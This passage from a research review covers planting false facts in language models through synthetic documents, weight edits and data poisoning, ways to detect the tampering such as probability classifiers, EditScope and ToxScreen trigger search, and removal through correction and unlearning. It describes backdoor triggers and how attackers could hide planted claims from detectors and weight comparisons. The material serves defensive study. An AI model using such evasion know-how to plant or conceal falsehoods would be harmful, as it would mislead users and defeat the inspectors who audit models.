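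In the same experiment, training on false claims made ordinary true and false statements harder to tell apart. Training on mathematical reasoning had a similarly large effect, but training on dialogue had none. The cause may therefore be a change in the type of text rather than the false claims themselves.

Tian and Rizoiu more carefully separated the effect of a falsehood from the effect of further training. Training Qwen3.5-9B on a false capital for Spain lowered its score on the MMLU exam questions by 4.39 points, but it ended only 0.31 points below a matched control trained on true statements. Training on false statements about the position of the spleen lowered the score by 8.0 points, but left it only 0.21 points below its control. Nearly all of the loss came from further training on repetitive text rather than from the falsehoods.

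Other evidence suggests that planted material may not affect practical tasks at all. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that SDF with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of models' answers to direct questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect one practical task, a test of gender bias. The researchers conclude that preferences stated in conversation carry over to actions more readily than facts from documents. However, the two experiments also differed in subject, and a critical view of factory farming doesn't imply a particular action as clearly as an oven temperature does.

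### Spillover into unrelated text

Training a model on a new text can also make a word from that text more likely where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this *priming*. They generated 1,320 short texts, most of them odd or false, around 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs and foods. They inserted one text at a time into the training of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by adding that it "can also be vermilion".

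The researchers measured priming as

S = average of P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword)

where the average covers unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, although the word would still appear only once in a hundred answers. A high score therefore doesn't always mean a visible error. But the researchers confirmed that models produced the primed words more often, sometimes in place of answers they had previously given with confidence. The effect was much weaker across themes, for example when a text about a colour preceded a question about jobs.

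The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword in the new text before training on it. When that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, the text usually caused priming, and when it was higher, the text caused very little. The pattern appeared after the model had seen the text just three times, once every 20 training batches. It was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

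Implausible claims seem to spread differently from plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues found that it was harder to get a model to use and defend an improbable claim, while Sun and colleagues found that an improbable word was more likely to appear in answers where it made no sense. The two groups measured different things, but both results suggest checking how surprising a text is to a model before training on it.

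Sun and colleagues tested two ways to reduce priming. The first was to rewrite a text so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word and made it more predictable. For "vermilion", a rewrite might first mention a bright red pigment. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the texts. The result also supports the idea that surprise causes priming, though not conclusively, because rewriting changes other features of a text too.

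The other method discards the largest 8% of the changes that training makes to the weights. In PaLM 2 this cut median priming by 96% and left memorisation of the text largely intact. The researchers found the method by accident and can't explain why it works or what causes priming. Priming grew along with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

Both methods make learning more precise whether or not the text is true, so an attacker could use them to keep a planted claim out of unrelated answers, where someone might notice it.

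SDF has a similar side effect. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won US approval. The model then brought up Relyvrio when asked a general question about how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced such mentions. So did starting every synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model wasn't trained to predict, which taught it to raise the subject mainly after that marker. Someone who poisons a small fine-tuning dataset without these precautions would probably make the falsehood easier to detect.

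### Deep beliefs and weak effects on decisions

Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims often shaped related tasks, while Tian and Rizoiu found only small effects on a game. The main reason is probably the difference in training documents. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that depended on the claim indirectly. Statements built from five templates should therefore produce near-perfect direct answers with little effect elsewhere, as in the capital game.

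The claims also differed in plausibility. SDF models used and defended the egregious claims least reliably, and "The capital of France is Berlin" would be one of these. Many of the most deeply implanted claims concerned recent events, about which the model had little or no contrary information.

Model size explains less. The capital experiments used mostly small models, and within the Qwen2.5 family the effect on the game shrank from 14.4 points to 3.1 as size increased. But the smallest Qwen model may have been affected more because it was already poor at the game, with an accuracy of 56.5% even after truthful training. The 9-billion-weight Gemma model also changed more than Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones took up implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

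The tests also differ in strictness. A judge that compares free text with two accounts can count one false detail as use of the claim, and it ignores ambiguous responses. The game counts every board, and the false capital can win only if several separate answers agree with it. But Tian and Rizoiu subtract the errors of a model with matched truthful training, while Slocum and colleagues mostly compare with the original model. The original model already favoured many of the false versions of events after the cutoff, so SDF accounts for only part of the high scores in that class.

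The bushfire results fit this explanation, since passages that told a story changed over 40% of open-ended answers about the fires. But those answers were close to the subject of the posts, so they don't test distant consequences. A more direct test would train models on varied documents about a false capital and then have them play the same game. If they still rarely chose the false city, the cause would have to be the implausibility of the claim or the design of the game, rather than the repetitive training text.

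## Detecting planted or edited facts

The simplest way to check whether someone has tampered with a downloaded model's facts is to ask it questions and compare the answers with a trusted reference. This can reveal false answers, but only if the questions cover the altered facts, and it doesn't separate planted falsehoods from ordinary mistakes. Correct answers don't rule out tampering either, because a planted falsehood can distort a model's decisions while its direct answers stay right.

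Researchers have therefore looked for traces that editing and poisoning leave. The traces people can look for depend on what they have access to. A chatbot's user sees only its outputs. Someone who downloads an open model can also examine its weights and activations, and perhaps compare it with an earlier copy. Usually only the developer has the training data.

### Signs in the outputs

Editing methods such as ROME often make the new answer far more probable than an answer learned in pretraining. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used this difference to classify facts as edited or original. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN (the last two train a second network to calculate the weight changes). They kept only the edits that still worked when they reworded the question.

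For each fact, they recorded the model's 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They then trained AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple rules, on 63 edited and 63 original facts. They report *recall*, the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged, and *precision*, the share of flagged facts that were edited.

As a check, they trained the same classifier on the unedited model, where it had nothing to detect. Its precision was about 50%, which suggests that the test sets held equal numbers of edited and original facts. If so, the share of original facts that the classifier wrongly flagged is

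false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table gives the results for GPT-J in percent, with false-alarm rates calculated in this way. zsRE is a set of ordinary factual questions.

| Editing method | zsRE, edits found | zsRE, false alarms | CounterFact, edits found | CounterFact, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94.5 | 1 | 89.2 | 11 |
| MEMIT | 89.8 | 17 | 73.4 | 21 |
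| MEND | 85.9 | 24 | 96.1 | 55 |
| MALMEN | 77.1 | 31 | 63.7 | 32 |

ROME edits were the easiest to find. MEND also raised the model's confidence in facts that nobody had edited, which probably explains the many false alarms for MEND. An attacker could avoid extreme probabilities by using a method that limits them, such as KLOD.

Users of commercial models rarely see 1,000 probabilities. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 highest and Claude returned none. A user could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this would be slow for a long list of facts.

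Li and colleagues also tried to identify what kind of edit someone had made. They used three editing methods to insert factual updates, misinformation, offensive statements, bias and misleading advice into four models. They trained eight classifiers to recognise these five types and to separate them from unedited knowledge. The lowest error rate was 13.82%. The classifiers did worst on unedited knowledge, which they tended to label as edited.

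Detectors may owe some of their success to recognising the subject of the text rather than signs of editing. A classifier given only the question and answer had an average F1 score of 0.78 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Adding the model's probabilities raised the average only to 0.80. Wording alone makes offensive text easy to recognise but does little to distinguish a false date from a true one.

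A classifier that recognises offensive questions doesn't need any trace of the edit. This could also explain why the classifiers did about as well when the editing method was unreliable, a result from which Li and colleagues conclude that even failed edits leave traces.

### Signs in the activations

With an open model, an inspector can also read the activations. *Has this Fact been Edited?* tests classifiers that use the top-layer vector at the question's last token. With this vector alone, the classifiers detected many ROME and MEMIT edits but did little better than chance on MEND and MALMEN edits. Adding the vector to the probabilities improved detection in some cases and worsened it in others.

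A detector trained on one version of a model can work on another. When the researchers trained their classifier on GPT-2 XL and tested it on an instruction-tuned version, its F1 score for ROME edits on zsRE was 95%, compared with 96.6% on the original. An inspector could therefore train a detector on edits made to a public model, then use it to check a modified version.

The detector was less reliable when the test facts also came from a different dataset. For ROME edits to GPT-J, the F1 score on zsRE fell from 98.0% to 82.7% when the training facts came from CounterFact. The score on CounterFact fell only from 90.7% to 89.6% when the training facts came from zsRE. For MALMEN edits, training on zsRE instead of CounterFact reduced the CounterFact score from 62.0% to 25.9% in GPT-J and from 67.7% to 6.8% in GPT-2 XL, where the detector must have missed nearly every edit.

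An inspector may also not know which editing method an attacker used. Mao and colleagues report that detectors found ROME and MEMIT edits accurately in GPT-2 XL but did not generalise well to unfamiliar methods. Li and colleagues are more optimistic, because their classifiers kept over 60% of their original performance in 111 of 144 comparisons across editing methods. But a classifier whose score falls from 0.84 to 0.51 still meets that threshold, so the two results don't really conflict. Unfamiliar wording could also make detectors fail, as it did for the probes that separated true statements from false ones.

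### Why most flagged facts would be genuine

Researchers usually test detectors on sets with a large share of edited facts. In a real model, planted facts would be rare, so most of the facts flagged by even a good detector would be genuine.

Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 facts, 10 of which are planted, using a detector with a sensitivity (recall) of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, the detector flags 9.5 of the planted facts and 499.5 of the 9,990 genuine ones, so only about 1.9% of the 509 flagged facts are planted.

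In general, if p is the share of planted facts, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags in this example to be real. The best result in the GPT-J table, for ROME edits on zsRE, has a false-alarm rate of about 1.4% before rounding. It would produce about 153 flags in the same example, of which 9 would be real. The ROME result on CounterFact would produce about 1,080, of which 9 would also be real.

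The detector would still be useful for deciding what to check first, since looking up 509 facts takes much less work than looking up 10,000. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would shorten the list to about 34 facts, of which 9 would be planted. Two detectors that both respond to high confidence would make many of the same mistakes, though, so the second would help less.

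The same arithmetic applies to whole models. If 10 of 10,000 models on a public site contain planted facts, a detector with these error rates will wrongly flag about 500 of the others.

### Inferring the new answer from the weights

All the detectors described so far need a list of facts to check. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents EditScope, a method meant to find the inserted answer without one. If someone has edited a model to give Lyon as the capital of France, EditScope should output "Lyon" even if no one mentions France.

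EditScope gives the model the same five meaningless tokens every time and varies the edited weight matrix, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while the text varies. The researchers made hundreds of practice edits, each with a known new answer. They put one edited matrix at a time into the model, ran the five tokens through it, and adjusted other weights in one layer until the model produced that edit's new answer, leaving the edited matrix unchanged.

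Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 matrices, then inserted matrices from edits not used in the training. With ROME edits, the model output the new answer in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama 3 8B and 91.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. On relations missing from the training edits, accuracy was still 87–99.7%. They attribute this mainly to overfitting, since ROME makes the new answer so strong that the model can output it without the original question.

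Youssef and colleagues assume that the inspector doesn't have the original matrix, but they made all their practice edits to that matrix. An inspector who has it could subtract it from the edited one to find the change. Without it, the inspector would have to practise on a related model, which might lower accuracy.

EditScope also doesn't identify the whole fact. A separate classifier predicted the relation, such as "capital of", from a compressed version of the edited matrix. With 30 possible relations, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for random guessing. The inspector would still have to find the subject, which in this example is the country. Asking which country has Lyon as its capital might not work, because ROME edits work in only one direction. The inspector would probably have to ask for the capital of each country in turn.

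EditScope trains only on edited matrices, so it would presumably produce an answer for an unedited one, and an inspector needs another way to decide whether anyone has edited the model. In the two GPT models, the similarity between a matrix's rows could reveal a ROME edit, because ROME moved most rows in the same direction and made them much more alike than the rows of unedited matrices. This sign was missing in Llama 3, where about half the rows moved in the opposite direction to the rest.

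### Undoing an edit without the original

Youssef and colleagues also tried to remove edits without knowing what they were. Their method uses *singular value decomposition*, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, like the change ROME makes. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, as measured by σ. If an edit is much stronger than anything else in the matrix, it should appear in the first few parts, so the researchers delete the first k.

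Suppose a matrix has parts with strengths 5, 3 and 1, and an edit adds another with strength 20 in a separate direction. Deleting the strongest part removes only the edit. If the edit has a strength of 2 instead, the inspector must delete the original parts with strengths 5 and 3 before reaching it.

In GPT-2 XL, the strongest part of the edited matrix was almost identical to the ROME edit (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several parts. The table shows how often, in percent, EditScope identified the new answer and how often deleting parts restored the original one. An answer counted as restored if the model's next token was the same as before the edit. Each figure is for the value of k that worked best.

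| Editing method | Model | New answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 62.9 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 74.4 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 71.0 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 54.9 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 81 |
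| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 64 |

A newer version of ROME gave similar results to the original. After batches of 1,000 edits, restoration rates were 47–67% for MEMIT and 63–81% for AlphaEdit.

Removing the false answer was easier than restoring the original one. At k = 15, Llama 3 still gave the inserted answer for only 6.5% of ROME edits, but it returned to its original answer for 80%. In other cases it gave a third answer. For example, it said the singer Doug Paisley was a citizen of Canada before the edit, Belgium after it, and the United States after the reversal. Qwen2.5-7B kept the inserted answer about a quarter of the time.

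AlphaEdit edits are harder to reverse than their restoration rates suggest. They are so weak compared with the rest of the matrix that the best result for Llama 3 required deleting 2,162 parts from each edited matrix. That is more than half, since these matrices have at most 4,096 parts. The researchers found no loss on six general language tests, but they ran those tests only after deleting 15 parts to reverse ROME edits, so the results don't show that a model would perform as well after the much larger deletion.

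Mao and colleagues conclude in their May 2026 benchmark that weight edits are difficult to revert without the original model. But they report reversal results only for false statements in the prompt, which offer little evidence against Youssef and colleagues' method. The success with GPT-2 XL shows that Mao and colleagues' conclusion is too broad. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, deleting parts left more than a third of the answers unrestored after ROME edits and nearly half after MEMIT edits. An inspector who has a clean copy of a model like that should use it instead.

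### Searching for a hidden trigger

Poisoned training changes more than a few matrices, so there is no single edit to extract. Most work on detecting poisoning concerns backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assume that the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

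One trigger was the word "pls", which made a model comply with harmful requests or label them as safe. To find such triggers, the researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This is easier than a real search, because the candidates always included the real trigger. An inspector who tries single tokens could miss a trigger that is a whole phrase. Methods that built inputs step by step, instead of trying tokens from a list, never found the planted trigger. They found *jailbreaks*, inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

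Jailbreaks also cause false alarms in the token search. In one poisoned Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but poor safety training could also make a model this easy to jailbreak.

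To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how an input affects the link between the model's weights and its behaviour. Let B be a number that measures how strongly the activations point towards refusing a request. The researchers calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights and x for the input. M describes how small changes to the input alter the effect of each weight on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives its overall size. They then compare σ₁ with and without a candidate trigger c:

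ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 6 when the inspector adds "pls", then ρ is 0.6. The idea is that a trigger bypasses the weights that normally produce a refusal, so σ₁ falls. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the real triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.7 when describing the method but 0.8 in its results, and it doesn't report a false-alarm rate for either. The cut-off therefore needs testing on new models.

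False-fact poisoning has no trigger to search for. The closest attack in ToxScreen made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. Hughes and colleagues point out that an inspector can't find this by searching over tokens without already suspecting that Musk is the target. The inspector could instead test a long list of people or countries, but would face the base-rate problem again. The refusal measure B also has no obvious equivalent for an arbitrary fact.

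### Comparing a model with an earlier copy

An inspector who has an earlier copy of the model can subtract the old weights from the new ones. This easily reveals a single ROME edit, which changes only one matrix. Li and colleagues call detection trivial when an earlier copy is available, but an attacker can hide an edit by also training the model for a legitimate purpose. Nearly all the weights then differ, and subtraction shows only that someone has changed the model.

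Comparing a model's activations before and after finetuning can reveal more about what the finetuning taught. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues ran original and finetuned models on unrelated text and measured the difference in their activations at the first few tokens. When they added this difference to a model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text that resembled the finetuning data. The method worked on various finetuned models, including some trained on synthetic documents that contained false facts. A language model trying to identify the subject of the finetuning also did much better with these results than when it could only question the finetuned model.

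This approach doesn't need a list of facts, but it is better at revealing the subject of the training than the exact claims. An inspector might learn that the training was about baking and would then have to check the model's answers about baking. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data largely removed the trace. Slocum and colleagues used such a mixture to implant false claims, so a model can learn a falsehood even when the trace is hidden.

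An attacker can also train against this kind of comparison. Hughes and colleagues penalised a model when its activations or outputs on clean inputs differed from those of a frozen original. With this penalty, backdoors that made a model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time on average (excluding the 8-billion-weight models, which the training had badly damaged). Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing requests worked about 9% of the time with the penalty and 39% without it. Hiding a false fact this way might be harder, because the model has to give the false answer to ordinary questions.

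General benchmarks can provide a weaker clue. In ToxScreen, the backdoored models' TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of models given the same finetuning without the poison, while scores on other benchmarks differed much less. Scores rose after some attacks and fell after others, so an inspector would have to treat a change in either direction as suspicious. Few inspectors would have such a closely matched clean model, and harmless finetuning on different data could also change the score.

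### Tracing an answer to training documents

If the training data is available, an inspector can look for the documents that led to a suspicious answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the open training data of the institute's OLMo models for word-for-word matches with an answer. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds.

A match shows that the model trained on those words, but not that they caused the answer. The search can also miss the source if the model rewords it or changes its numbers, as often happened in the bushfire experiment.

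*Influence methods* estimate which training documents caused an answer. They calculate each document's *gradient*, the direction training on it would move the weights, and compare it with the direction that would make the answer more probable. If the two directions are similar, the document gets a high score and probably supported the answer. A document can therefore score highly without sharing any words with the answer.

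In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues applied an influence method to a model with 8 billion weights and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. The method was better than ordinary text search at finding the documents that affected the model's predictions, but text search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. Someone looking for planted documents would want to use both, because an influential document may have taught the model only a related pattern, and a passage that states a falsehood may have had little effect.

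Training data can't always be checked for poison, because attackers may delete the poisoned data and developers of open models often don't publish their training data. According to Hughes and colleagues, a 2026 method by Bullwinkel and colleagues extracts poisoned data that a model has memorised from its weights. The method assumes that the attacker placed one fixed trigger phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt, so it isn't designed for false facts that appear without a trigger.

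Searching the training data also can't find a fact that someone inserted by editing the weights, because no document needs to contain it. If a model confidently gives a false answer that has no apparent source in its data, an inspector has some reason to examine the weights. But unedited models also make such errors, for example by answering with a common association.

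## Preventing, correcting and removing false knowledge

Developers can start by checking the training data for false claims, since any they keep out won't have to be found and removed later. If a model has already learned a falsehood, they can train it on the correct fact or try to make it forget the false claim. While the model is in use, they can also screen its answers or give it trusted documents.

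### Checking where text comes from

Developers already filter web pages for quality, but quality filters don't check whether a page is true. Graf and colleagues added a comment to a saved page, and the comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page passed the Dolma 3 quality filter with a score almost 300 times the minimum. The filter scores the page as a whole, so a single comment has little effect.

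They suggest three other measures. A developer could separate user comments from the main text, then drop them or filter them more strictly. The developer could also give less weight in the training data to pages that let anyone post without an account. Finally, the developer could compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls to find new comments, and treat those as riskier.

Graf and colleagues did not test these checks, and each has a drawback. Dropping comments also removes discussions in which readers correct a page's mistakes. In Graf and colleagues' survey of comment platforms, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without an account, so an attacker who registers accounts could still use the rest. Comparing snapshots flags legitimate new comments along with planted ones, and misses any comment posted before the first snapshot. None of these checks would stop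 someone from publishing a false claim on their own website, as Germain did.

Website owners can also make planting harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and removing repetitive comments. About 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress, so safer default settings there could protect many sites.

### What rewriting and topic filters remove

Rewriting web text with a language model removes crude poison much more reliably than it removes plausible false claims. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Planted random characters and repeated instructions survived on about 1% of pages and trigger phrases on 6.7%, while planted brand claims survived on about two thirds. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, including any fluent false claims.

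Rewriting may still weaken such claims. Only 34.3% of pages kept the claim in a question-and-answer format, and in the largest models that Graf and colleagues trained, claims without that format had almost no effect after instruction tuning. But rewriting each page several times would show the model the same falsehood in different wordings, which makes a fact easier to recall. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten pages, so they can't show which effect is larger.

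A more drastic measure is to remove a whole subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the subject through further training on up to 300 million tokens. On this test, filtering did over ten times better than existing protections that developers add after pretraining.

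However, the filtered models could still use information about biological threats given in the prompt. Topic filtering also suits dangerous subjects better than false claims, because it removes true statements too. If a filter removes 990 of 1,000 true statements about a drug but misses all 10 false ones, the share of false statements rises from about 1% to 50%. By the earlier calculation about competing statements, the model would then be as likely to give the false answer as the true one.

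### More clean text or explicit correction

More training on ordinary text might make a finished model forget a falsehood. There is some reason to expect this, since Chang and colleagues found that newly learned facts fade, and instruction tuning weakened the planted brand preferences. Tian and Rizoiu tested the idea on models that had learned false capitals for some countries. They trained some of these models on text that did not mention those countries, and others on the same amount of text stating the true capitals.

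Training on clean text did not remove the falsehoods from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across three runs, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 of 165 before this training to 146 after it. Given the true and false capitals to choose between, the models chose the true one in 14 of 165 cases after training on clean text, compared with 163 of 165 after correction.

One test each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had similar results. After training on new clean text, Llama still gave the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences and Gemma in all 12. After correction, both gave the true capital in all 12, and further training on unrelated text did not bring the false one back.

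Text about other countries contains no statements about the affected capitals, true or false, so it does little to change the balance between the two. The false capitals probably lasted longer than Chang and colleagues' invented facts because training included 1,000 statements per country, while each passage of invented facts was shown at most ten times.

### Correct answers without correct decisions

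Correction can restore a fact while damaging the model's ability to use it. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about 11 capitals with a false one, so that the countries effectively swapped capitals. They then trained both the poisoned models and clean models on the true statements.

The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, so checking the fact directly would not have revealed a problem. But in Guess the Capital, the game in which a program uses the model's yes-or-no answers to pick a city, their accuracy was 10.8%, compared with 12.5% for picking at random. The clean models scored 88.4% after the same correction.

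After correction, the models' answers were almost unrelated to the correct ones. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which "true" was correct, and to 49.0% of the others. The false capitals had not returned, since the program picked them on only 25 of 825 boards. Before correction, the poisoned models had scored 81–94% in the game, so the correction destroyed an ability that poisoning had left mostly intact.

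Further training of any kind may cause some of this damage. In one of the three runs, the reported differences imply that training on clean text alone lowered the poisoned model's accuracy to about 60% or less. In the other two, correction did far more damage than training on clean text.

The effect was smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, poisoned and clean models both preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons. The poisoned models' game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and they did better than the clean models in some runs and worse in others.

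Even then, the poisoned models favored the true capital less strongly than the clean ones did. The true capital's log probability typically exceeded the false one's by about 5 in the corrected poisoned models and by 13–17 in the corrected clean ones. When Tian and Rizoiu told the models to play as if the false capital were correct, the program chose it on 125 of 165 boards with the poisoned models and 72 with the clean ones.

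The severe loss appeared in one model, in three runs that each used a different set of capitals. Tian and Rizoiu tried nine combinations of model and type of fact, but in six the clean models failed the entry test for the game. In two others, some clean models also became worse at the game after correction, so the loss in those two can't be attributed to poisoning.

The correction also used the same schedule as the false statements. More varied documents might restore a fact with less damage, since variety makes implanted facts easier to use in new contexts. Sun and colleagues' remedies could also limit spillover. Until someone tests these approaches, a developer who corrects a fact should also check tasks that depend on it.

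### How unlearning works

Correction teaches a model the true fact, whereas *unlearning* is meant to remove particular knowledge. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the ideal result as a model that behaves as if developers had retrained it without the unwanted documents. If those documents say that Lyon is the capital of France, the ideal model would answer "Paris", because its training data would still include the true statements.

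Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so researchers try to approximate the result. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by minimising

forgetting loss = log p(unwanted answer | question)

If the probability of the unwanted answer falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and then to 0.005, this loss falls from −0.7 to −3.0 and then to −5.3. It has no minimum, so training can keep changing the weights until the model produces nonsense. Researchers usually add a second term that rewards the model for preserving other knowledge:

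total loss = forgetting loss + λ × loss on text to keep

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) also weakens the forgetting step as it takes effect. If p₀ is the original probability of the unwanted answer and p is its current probability, the loss is

NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀))

Here σ is the same function used to score the capital game, and β controls how quickly the step weakens. With β = 1, the push against the answer starts at the same strength as in gradient ascent. It drops to 18% of that strength when p is a tenth of p₀, and to 2% when p is a hundredth of p₀.

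Other methods are designed to suppress knowledge without removing it. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) trains some layers to replace the activations for an unwanted subject with a fixed random vector. Developers can also train the model to answer "I don't know".

These methods don't teach the model the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is Paris, but a model gives Lyon a probability of 60%, Marseille 25% and Paris 10%. Lowering the probability of Lyon may simply make Marseille the top answer, just as reversing an edit sometimes produced a third answer. Developers would therefore usually have to add a correction as well as remove the falsehood. They also have to know which claim to remove, so unlearning can't replace detecting false claims.

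### Whether unlearning erases or hides a fact

Ren and colleagues report that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes knowledge, and that the evidence increasingly suggests it only suppresses the knowledge. In one experiment they cite, a model that no longer answered a full question correctly could still answer when given only part of the question.

A stricter test is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether it recovers the others. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger chose facts that a model could not infer from one another. Retraining on some of them recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the rest. The retraining data did not contain those facts, so the weights must still have held them.

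In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on facts about celebrities in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. After unlearning, they retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts, or on 1,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. The table shows accuracy in percent. Before any unlearning, accuracy on the facts that the models were meant to keep was 89.2% for Llama and 74.8% for Qwen.

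| Model | Unlearning method | Facts to keep | Other forgotten facts, after retraining on 10% | After retraining on 30% | Forgotten facts, after ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 58.4 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama | Gradient ascent with text to keep | 81.0 | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama | NPO | 77.6 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama | RMU | 77.8 | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
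| Llama | SSIUU | 84.7 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 36.2 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent with text to keep | 62.1 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen | NPO | 72.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen | RMU | 66.0 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | SSIUU | 75.9 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

The researchers kept only three-option questions that the unlearned model answered incorrectly, so accuracy started at zero, but a model guessing at random would score about 33%. Scores of 50–75% show that forgotten facts returned, but scores below 33%, which include nearly all the results after training on ordinary examples, do not show this. The percentages suggest that each test had only about 20 questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

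### Why hidden facts return

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause by estimating how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer:

contribution = activation × change in the answer's probability per unit of activation

Suppose one neuron contributes +3 to the answer "Paris". Unlearning could reduce this to zero, or it could leave the +3 in place and make another neuron contribute −4. The model would stop answering "Paris" in both cases, but in the second, later training that weakens the −4 could bring the answer back.

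The standard methods mostly produced the second pattern, in which negative contributions grew more than positive ones shrank. The researchers' own method, SSIUU, penalises the growth of negative contributions during unlearning. In Llama, the correlation between neurons' contributions before and after retraining was 0.99 for SSIUU and 0.73 for gradient ascent. This supports the explanation, although each contribution is a local estimate and may not predict the effect of removing the neuron.

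SSIUU reduces the return of forgotten facts but doesn't prevent it. In a second test, the researchers taught Llama facts about invented authors, then made it forget some of them. They scored each answer by how much of the correct text it contained. After SSIUU the score was 17.8%, but retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised it to 31.8% on the rest. With the method SSIUU builds on, which combines gradient ascent with training on text to keep, the score rose from 19.3% to 45.4%, nearly twice as large an increase.

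### Traces that remain in the activations

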